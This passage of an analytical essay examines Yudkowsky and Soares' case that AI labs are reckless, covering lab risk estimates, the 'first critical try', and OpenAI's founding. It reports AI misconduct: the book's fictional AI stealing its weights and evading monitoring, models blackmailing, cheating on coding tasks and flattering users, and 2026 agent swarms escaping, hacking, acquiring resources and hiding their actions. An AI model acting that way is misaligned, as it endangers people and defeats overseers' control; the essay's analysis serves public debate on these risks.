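# Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI on why labs that admit the risk are reckless to build advanced AI

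## Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are researchers and writers who expect artificial intelligence, on its present course, to end in human extinction. Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which says it has warned of this danger for more than two decades. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014 and is now its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case to general readers. From that case, they argue that a lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) is reckless if it says AI might kill everyone and builds it anyway.

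Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean AI that substantially surpasses humans at every kind of mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want. Yudkowsky and Soares see the labs as caught in a race, in which each developer moves faster or takes more risk because others might get there first. They ask instead for an indefinite, internationally enforced halt to progress toward superintelligence. People in this debate often compare their "p(doom)", their own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, though definitions vary.

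The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Reviewers disagreed sharply about it. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, likened reading it to hanging out with annoying college students on mushrooms. Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio praised the book.

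### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This wording appears in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book by Kraus (2025) for the security and law publication Lawfare. They therefore leave room for a harmless superintelligence, provided people first find very different methods or come to understand these systems far better. The thesis also includes no date, so someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years off could accept it in full. Soares himself told a podcast that he puts more than even odds on humanity having less than a decade.

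Their reasoning starts from the claim that human ability is not a natural limit for machines. *The Problem* (2024), a statement of MIRI's position, cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence. It learned the board game Go from scratch, without studying human games, and could outplay every human after three days. Hardware gives machines further advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AI can also speed up the improvement of AI, a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". MIRI therefore thinks AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

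Nobody writes down the goals of a modern AI model. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called "weights", into repetitive mathematical structures. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts those numbers for months while processing trillions of words. The resulting model works, but no one can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

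Yudkowsky and Soares say a system "wants" an outcome if it steadily steers toward it, whether or not it has anything like feelings. In this sense, the chess program Stockfish wants to win, because it defends its pieces and lays traps. Training favours whatever succeeds, and systems that steer steadily toward an outcome succeed more often, so they argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want. Companies also have a commercial incentive to build such systems, because they hope to profit from agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

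Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training may not produce the goals a lab intends. Natural selection favoured organisms that reproduce, yet it produced humans who crave ice cream and use contraception. Human desires tracked reproductive success in the environment where they formed, but diverged from it in a new one. Similarly, a lab might reward helpful and honest answers throughout training and end up with a system whose drives merely coincided with helpfulness under those conditions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, identifies the orthogonality thesis as crucial to the case. According to this thesis, great intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system kind.

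Such a system would not need to hate people to destroy them. A reviewer for UnHerd gives the example of chimpanzees, which humans have nearly driven to extinction without intending to. Soares told Albergotti that "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Three chapters of the book follow a fictional AI named Sable, which steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic self-replicating factories. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present the story as a forecast of how a superintelligence would kill people. Soares likens his confidence to that of someone watching a challenger play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He is sure who will win but much less sure which piece will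 deliver checkmate.

### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn from failure, as when investigators study a plane crash and later aircraft are safer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI labs can do the same while a badly aligned system lacks the power to kill everyone or resist correction, because its developers can test it, watch it fail and repair it. Once a system is powerful enough that an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, it must never make one. The first such system is the first critical try. Its makers will have developed every alignment method on weaker systems, and those methods have to work the first time.

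This leaves room for thousands of earlier attempts, but all of them take place under different conditions. A system with no realistic way to escape may behave well for that reason alone, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could escape. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and then expecting it to survive near Mars. According to the UnHerd review, about 30% of new rocket types explode on their first flight despite all the testing on the ground. Their builders can build another rocket. The book also cites nuclear reactors and computer security as fields with thin margins for error. In a reactor, a self-amplifying reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond. In computer security, a defence must hold against an intelligent adversary looking for a case nobody considered, and with superintelligence that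 adversary could be the system the defence is supposed to contain.

The charge of recklessness depends most on the claim that humanity would not survive a mistake with superintelligence. A lab could defend pressing ahead as the way to learn if humanity could survive the mistakes, but not if a mistake would kill billions of people who never agreed to the experiment.

Critics doubt there is any such line. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems so strong that building them is a point of no return. Mechanize, an AI company that its critics accuse of helping to bring about the disaster, makes the same objection. It argues that nobody could easily switch Microsoft off, yet Microsoft cannot take over the world, and that AI systems should also pass through a long middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems.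 Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the speed of the transition makes little difference, just as captive dragons will roast their keepers once grown, whether they grow up quickly or slowly.

An analogy with imaginary animals proves little, but the reply is right that some system will be the first whose failure nobody can undo, however smooth the progress. Smooth progress does affect how closely the last safe test resembles the first dangerous run. The lessons from testing may carry over if abilities rise gradually, but they may not if abilities leap, as human intelligence leapt past that of chimpanzees once brains had grown several times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that a leap is coming, nor have their critics ruled one out.

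### How hard is alignment?

Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The difficulty of alignment depends in large part on how closely training resembles evolution. The researcher Quintin Pope, whom the UnHerd review cites, thinks training is more like human learning than like natural selection, which would make dangerous values unlikely to arise by accident. Mechanize argues that training differs from evolution because evolution could shape the brain only through the genome, which can pass on only limited information and nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network directly. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, set clever tests and change course.

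These differences weaken the analogy considerably, because they suggest that developers have much finer control over behaviour than evolution had. But developers still cannot read a model's goals from its weights, so the worry about behaviour in unfamiliar conditions remains, though the argument for it is too weak to justify the book's confidence.

Developers might also use AI to help solve alignment, which Kraus considers perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help researchers look inside models, but answer that seeing a problem is not the same as being able to fix it. They argue that an AI able to find the solution by itself would already be too capable to trust. In the book's online supplement, they go further and assert that humans cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones. Kraus finds that rather bold, and thinks it hard to rule out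 a middle period in which systems are clever enough to produce useful ideas and still reliable enough not to kill anyone.

Mechanize's more damaging charge is that no observation could count against the theory. Millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained the models to imitate people and seem friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about what drives them. Yet they also list blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattery of users as signs of "alien drives". Mechanize objects that if bad behaviour counts as evidence, good behaviour must count too, and that the bad behaviour on the list looks very human. Albergotti, who has no AI company to defend, also found that there was "really no way to disprove" the book.

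The final prediction can't be tested in advance, since the only full test would be the catastrophe. The premises are easier to check. If trained systems acquire drives that nobody chose, more capable agents should show more purposeful behaviour outside their instructions, and a long run of powerful agents that stayed within bounds should lower confidence in the theory. Yudkowsky's record also calls for some caution. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled his earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer added that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

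### The runaway agents of 2026

In September 2026, on the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's forum name) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year in a post of the same name. They report that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. The post describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They also describe a similar incident in which an Anthropic model manipulated people. They say OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned only in August that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

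The best-known target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gioino reports that about 700 OpenAI agents were involved and that many tried to hide what they had done. Soares told the same podcast that the incident gave him hope, because the public had seen some of what he warns about without any known permanent damage.

Others thought the commentary went further than the facts supported. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of successive secret "AI civilizations" inside OpenAI dangerously misleading. Seth still granted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that labs must greatly improve how they test and confine them. Marcus (2026) sided with Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argued that OpenAI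 had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server rather than cheating or hacking.

Higgins's reading weakens the book's argument less than he may think, because the argument doesn't depend on malice. A capable system that takes an effective route its makers did not foresee is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The incidents support the claim that developers cannot fully predict what their agents will pursue, and they show that a leading lab can be slow to disclose trouble. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, since none of them shows a stable goal that conflicts with human survival or an ability to resist people determined to stop it. They also fall on the side of Yudkowsky and Soares's dividing line where people can still survive a failure. An optimist can point out that people found the problem and can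 now fix it, but Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a fix for these agents may not work on a far stronger system.

### Would it win, and what would happen first?

Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power and that people in the Sable story had several chances to stop the AI. Labs could guard their weights better, biology laboratories could tighten security, and cheap, fast models could monitor stronger ones for signs of scheming. Developing new weapons also requires experiments, which take time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data, rely on simulation, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus concedes that the gains could be very large but doubts that self-replicating factories would be easy to build, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

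He also expects billions of other capable agents to exist by then, some of which might help restrain a rogue one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead. Hundreds of agents did act together in the summer of 2026, which gives this reply some support. But they all came from one company, so this is little evidence of how rival systems would treat each other.

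Kraus's remaining doubt is that the world around Sable seems implausibly passive. When the story opens, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers run no real safety tests, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects an AI of the attacks that follow. The real world has been less passive. MIRI itself writes that a global conversation has begun, after a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees. Kraus was right that visible trouble would cause alarm, but alarm may not lead to effective action. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

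### Serious risk at lower odds

Many people who take the danger seriously put the odds far below the book's near-certainty. Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself a "boring moderate", puts the chance that AI kills everyone below 25%. Pope and his colleague Nora Belrose argue that AI is easy to control but still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%. In a late 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

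Opinion remains divided. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI carries many real risks but dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in November that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

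The risk would still be serious even if extinction were much less likely than the book claims. A 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people now alive amounts to 83 million expected deaths. The UnHerd reviewer suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident, but still considers a 25% chance at least a thousand times higher than is acceptable.

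## What they make of the labs' own risk estimates

Several people who run the leading labs, or who have led safety work in them, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the labs are reckless to build advanced AI even if these estimates are correct, and that the estimates are too low.

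### The estimates

| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, cofounder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10 to 25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI's former alignment lead | 2023 | More than 10%, less than 90% | p(doom), with no further definition |
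| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute | October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI |

Legg's and Leike's words come from another page of the supplement, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Legg added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. An interviewer suggested Leike's range, and Leike said he would probably give the same one. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei gave his 2025 figure at a conference when asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hates. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that he was more interested in the 75% chance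 that things go "really, really well".

Hubinger made his statement after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, gave his own figure, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Manx Radio (2026) quotes Hubinger as calling the risk from today's models low. He instead fears a superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself.

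Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says he is "not claiming precision" with his 50% figure. He means that the most basic disputes about AI safety remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause now.

Larger groups of experts tend to give lower numbers. The newest survey of AI researchers found in November that more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The best source for recent odds is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, its experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people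 within five years. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and comes to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% if progress is slow.

The supplement relies on an older survey, from 2022, in which 48% of 738 researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, which covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority must have given very high answers to pull the mean that far above the median.

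### If the figures are right

Recklessness depends on what a person believes at the time. Someone who speeds down a street believing there is a one in ten chance that a child is in the road is reckless even if the road is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore use the labs' own estimates to argue that the labs are reckless, without showing that the estimates are accurate.

The supplement compares the figures with the standards of bridge builders. Structural engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) over fifty years. Amodei's range of 10 to 25% is 10,000 to 25,000 times higher. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a bridge had that chance of killing even one person, any sane engineer would consider it closer to homicide than to normal practice, and the government would close the bridge at once. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)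 makes a similar comparison with a hypothetical Boeing safety chief who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

The comparison is loose in several places, but correcting for time span and severity makes the labs look worse. Amodei's range has no end date, whereas the bridge standard covers fifty years. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in a decade allows a closer match. It works out to roughly 1% a year, about 50,000 times the bridge's 1 in 5 million a year. A collapsing bridge also kills at most the people on or under it, while a civilization-scale disaster could kill billions even if it falls short of extinction.

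Some differences between bridges and AI help the labs' case. A bridge engineer who finds a 10% risk can add steel or choose a proven design. Nobody has a proven design for superintelligence, so holding AI to the bridge standard would amount to a ban for now. Yudkowsky and Soares welcome that result, but someone who expects enormous benefits from AI may reasonably ask why AI should have to meet a standard for bridges. The engineer's estimate is also for one structure, while Amodei's is for a whole technology that other companies are building too. A lab can reply that most of the risk exists whether or not it takes part, and that a careful lab lowers it.

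That reply needs its own argument, but the gap is large even without the most alarming figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, few of whom could gain from exaggerating, still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% even if progress is slow. That is a thousand times the bridge standard, for an event that would kill at least 800 million people. If Amodei's lower figure were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be a hundred times the standard.

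### Why the figures may be too low

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge. Other engineers have sent letters about specific problems with the retaining walls and the digging, but the contractor dismisses them and says there is at most a 20% chance of running into obstacles. That estimate might be credible from a veteran if one in five of their past bridges had run late or over budget, but this contractor has no record to base it on. To Yudkowsky and Soares, the 20% sounds like what people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone.

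The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this kind of error the planning fallacy. People tend to predict how a project will go by imagining their plan unfolding instead of checking how similar projects turned out, so they underestimate delays and costs. Founders may be especially prone to it, because people who expect to fail rarely start companies. The supplement adds that lab leaders can't give even a mildly detailed plan for the known technical problems. Hubinger's admission a year later supports this, at least for Anthropic. Coxon also wrote that executives soften their language in the press and express fear in private, which would make their published figures too low.

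Safety researchers may err in the other direction. People who already fear AI are more likely to take a job in alignment, just as optimists are more likely to found a company. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% before it began, ten times the median in the survey of researchers. The gap gives an idea of how much self-selection can matter, though the wording and timing also differed. Amodei is a founder who also worries about safety, so it is hard to guess which way his estimate leans.

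The contractor analogy also supports only part of their argument. Bridges are often late and over budget, but most of them stand up. The planning fallacy is a good reason to expect alignment to take longer and prove harder than the labs say. It does not show that people will launch a superintelligence anyway, or that the result will kill everyone. For those conclusions, Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try.

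### How people live with such numbers

If the people in charge believe these figures, their calm needs explaining. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in the cynical explanation that each engineer barely affects the outcome and might as well get rich. They quote Elon Musk, who said in 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But they doubt that incentives explain most of the behaviour. Inventors have often harmed themselves. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died when one of his engines exploded in 1930, and the engineer Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Unlike Midgley, who deluded himself about the danger of lead, many AI executives openly acknowledge that AI is dangerous.

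One explanation in the supplement is that a profession can get used to a risk. In the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate then stayed level for more than two decades. Anaesthetists had plenty of information about safety, but the legal scholars David Hyman and Charles Silver suggest that they had grown accustomed to a rate that looked excellent compared with the rest of medicine, and so treated each death as an unpreventable tragedy. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and deaths fell about a hundredfold.

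Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI researchers who casually trade p(doom) figures at work have become similarly used to danger. The anaesthesia case shows that intelligent, well-informed people can tolerate a needless risk for decades. But anaesthetists could count deaths to see whether a reform worked, whereas AI researchers have no such record for extinction. Nor does anyone know of a simple reform that would cut the risk a hundredfold.

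Scope neglect is the tendency to react to a problem without regard to its size, so that a threat to billions feels little worse than a threat to thousands. Yudkowsky and Soares see an extreme case in Amodei's 2023 interview, where he added that his estimate left a 75 to 90% chance that "everything goes fine". In a 2006 essay, Yudkowsky observed that people who would never think of hurting a child can discuss human extinction with perfect calm, as if it belonged to a separate category of thought.

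Yudkowsky and Soares think lab leaders, like other clever people, get attached to hopeful ideas. They think an appealing vision of alignment is hard to give up because it makes the engineering problems look trivial and is hard to test. They see a similar attachment in the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in two fields and still promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for everything from cancer to heart disease.

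Finally, they suggest that some executives don't feel what they say. Before he cofounded OpenAI, Sam Altman remarked that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares say the remark has a "missing mood", a phrase they take from the economist Bryan Caplan. Someone who pictured the death of their friends and their friends' children would show grief, horror, or a desperate wish to prevent it. They suspect that Altman and others had heard arguments they didn't want to dismiss, and that joking about the danger made them sound visionary and relaxed.

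Much of this is guesswork, which the supplement marks with phrases like "we suspect" and "our guess". It also says that the executives' exact excuses don't matter. The mathematician Timothy Gowers offers some support from outside the labs for the idea of unfelt belief. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he long resisted thinking about the subject because he feared the moral duties that belief would bring. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to accept a 30% risk and did little about it. But Gowers was describing his own mind, while Yudkowsky and Soares are inferring what other people think from a few public remarks.

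The events of September 2026 also fit the guess poorly. Coxon gave up his job, and Axios found dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI "increasingly spooked and concerned". They now show the alarm that was missing, yet most of them are still at work. This need not weaken the charge of recklessness, because people who fully feel a danger and carry on without a good reason are harder to excuse than people who only half-believe it.

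### Hunches and hype

The figures in the table do not measure the same thing. Legg's estimate covers the first year after human-level AI and Hubinger's the next ten years, while Amodei gives no period. Irving's estimate is the chance that everyone dies, whereas Amodei's is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could leave most people alive. How the bad outcome is defined can more than double an estimate. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him simply at 46%, in the same column as people who may have meant extinction.

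Surveys have the same problem. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts saw a one in five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions within five years. That is far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 1% by 2030, but it includes capabilities that may never kill anybody. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and divided they are. When they asked more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. That result is weak evidence about the odds of extinction, since a person can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misuse that is already happening.

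Yudkowsky and Soares object that a single p(doom) number does not distinguish people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. If everyone assumes it can't, they write in the supplement, high estimates could become self-fulfilling.

All of these numbers are hunches. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the risk at more than 50% and also at 10 to 20%. He told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yudkowsky's own estimate, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts above 95%, is also a hunch, because he bases it on arguments about alignment rather than on any record of similar cases. He rejects the 99.999% that Hinton once attributed to him and calls that degree of confidence insane.

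Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an unreliable estimate can be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger because the estimates are unreliable, but it also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares' own near-certainty. If a guess of 10% is wrong, the true risk has much more room to be higher than lower, and the reverse holds for a guess of 95%. Unreliable estimates are therefore a reason to be alarmed by the labs' plans and also a reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain. The bridge comparison depends only on the first reason.

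Some critics think people at the labs don't mean what they say about the risk. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. When Hubinger spoke out, Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people took his post for "fear marketing". Others suspect that the big labs want regulation that would hold back smaller rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree with the critics. They suspect that talk of the end of the world helped executives win attention and tens of millions of dollars in 2015.

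But hype explains only some of these cases. Legg gave his estimate in 2011, long before there were chatbots to sell, Coxon made his statement on leaving, and Irving published his after years in government. If lab leaders invent a risk of extinction to raise the share price, they are not reckless in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares mean, but they are deceiving the public about whether their product could kill people. The motives of the people giving these warnings also do not determine how large the risk is.

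### Can large benefits justify large risks?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped draw attention to extinction risk, thinks critics of the labs count the risks of superintelligence but not its potential benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that building it is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

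His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. On average, people now alive have about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Building then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same sum would allow a risk of up to 33%. That is above Amodei's range, though below Irving's 50%.

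Few people propose never building superintelligence, and Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves seem to favour building it eventually. He therefore also models delay, during which people keep dying but researchers have time to reduce the risk. In his model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but if the risk starts extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, it is best never to launch. The disagreement is then about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much a delay would help. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Counting only those lives, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who starts from a 25% risk, that is a modest reduction to ask of a year's research, although nobody can yet measure whether the research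 has achieved it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save the family in the back five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström concedes that AI offers far more than five minutes, but the stakes are also far greater, nobody knows the odds, and the labs, unlike the driver, haven't asked the people they are putting at risk.

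Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction for the sake of AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying this kind of limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

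Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, that the model leaves out future generations and much of what living people care about. He thinks most people would not accept a 95% risk, or even a 1% risk, of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom says openly that he considers only people now alive, and according to a note at the top of an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a full verdict would have to weigh other important factors. Bostrom's calculation is still an answer to anyone who thinks a 10% risk of extinction is too high whatever the benefits.

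It does not answer Häggström's complaint about consent. The surgery comparison fails here because a heart patient can refuse the operation, while a lab that builds superintelligence takes the risk on everyone's behalf. That includes healthy 20-year-olds, who have much less reason to accept it than someone who is dying. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, which no lab has sought.

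## OpenAI's founding and the case for joining the race to make it safer

Lab leaders who think AI could be catastrophic often defend their work by saying that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should get there first. OpenAI began with a version of this argument. Yudkowsky thinks the harm from OpenAI's launch outweighs everything else its founders have achieved.

### The argument for a careful entrant

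Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wrote in their launch statement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that it would then be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Shortly before, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading lab. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Musk had fallen out with Google's cofounder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk could therefore see leaving the field to Google as the reckless choice.

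Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, describes its work as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier. Amodei gave fuller reasons in a November 2026 essay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That assurance depends heavily on the company's own judgement because, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it fails to control its models' risks.

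Musk's 2025 remark about preferring to be a participant is a weaker version of the argument. He had once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", and said he had moved slowly because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". A personal wish to take part gives nobody else a reason to welcome a new entrant. To give them one, a careful entrant must show that it would build AI more safely than whoever would otherwise win, and that its arrival won't make everyone rush.

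### Yudkowsky's case against the launch

In 2021 Yudkowsky tweeted that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He wrote that the net impact of the founders' lives was their contribution to this harm, "plus a rounding error". Big Think quotes him telling the podcaster Ezra Klein in October 2025 that the day OpenAI launched was the day he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this".

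Part of the complaint is that OpenAI gave DeepMind a serious competitor. A lab with a clear lead can slow down when its systems start to look dangerous. Two labs that are about equally advanced have to trust each other before either slows down, and each can justify continuing by saying that the other won't wait.

Yudkowsky also objected to OpenAI's promise of openness. Its founders encouraged researchers to publish their work, partly so that no single company would control AI. Yudkowsky thought it hardly matters who controls a superintelligence if nobody knows how to align one, and that sharing the technology only increases the number of people who can cause the disaster. People who agreed with him later pointed to OpenAI's published work on its GPT language models and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. They argued that this work showed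 other companies what to build and investors what to fund.

Defenders of openness replied that secrecy can make a race worse. A lab that knows it is only a few weeks behind has time to stop and think about safety, while a lab that can't see its rivals' progress may assume the worst and rush. That is a reasonable argument for labs sharing information with one another, but a much weaker one for publishing to the whole world, which also helps companies that haven't yet joined the race.

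The "spirit of cooperation" is the hardest part of the charge to assess. Even people sympathetic to Yudkowsky asked what it had consisted of and whether it would have survived once AI became profitable. The founders did consult people who worried about safety. Months before the launch, Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park, California, with guests including Amodei and Christiano, to discuss starting a research organisation.

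### Would the race have happened anyway?

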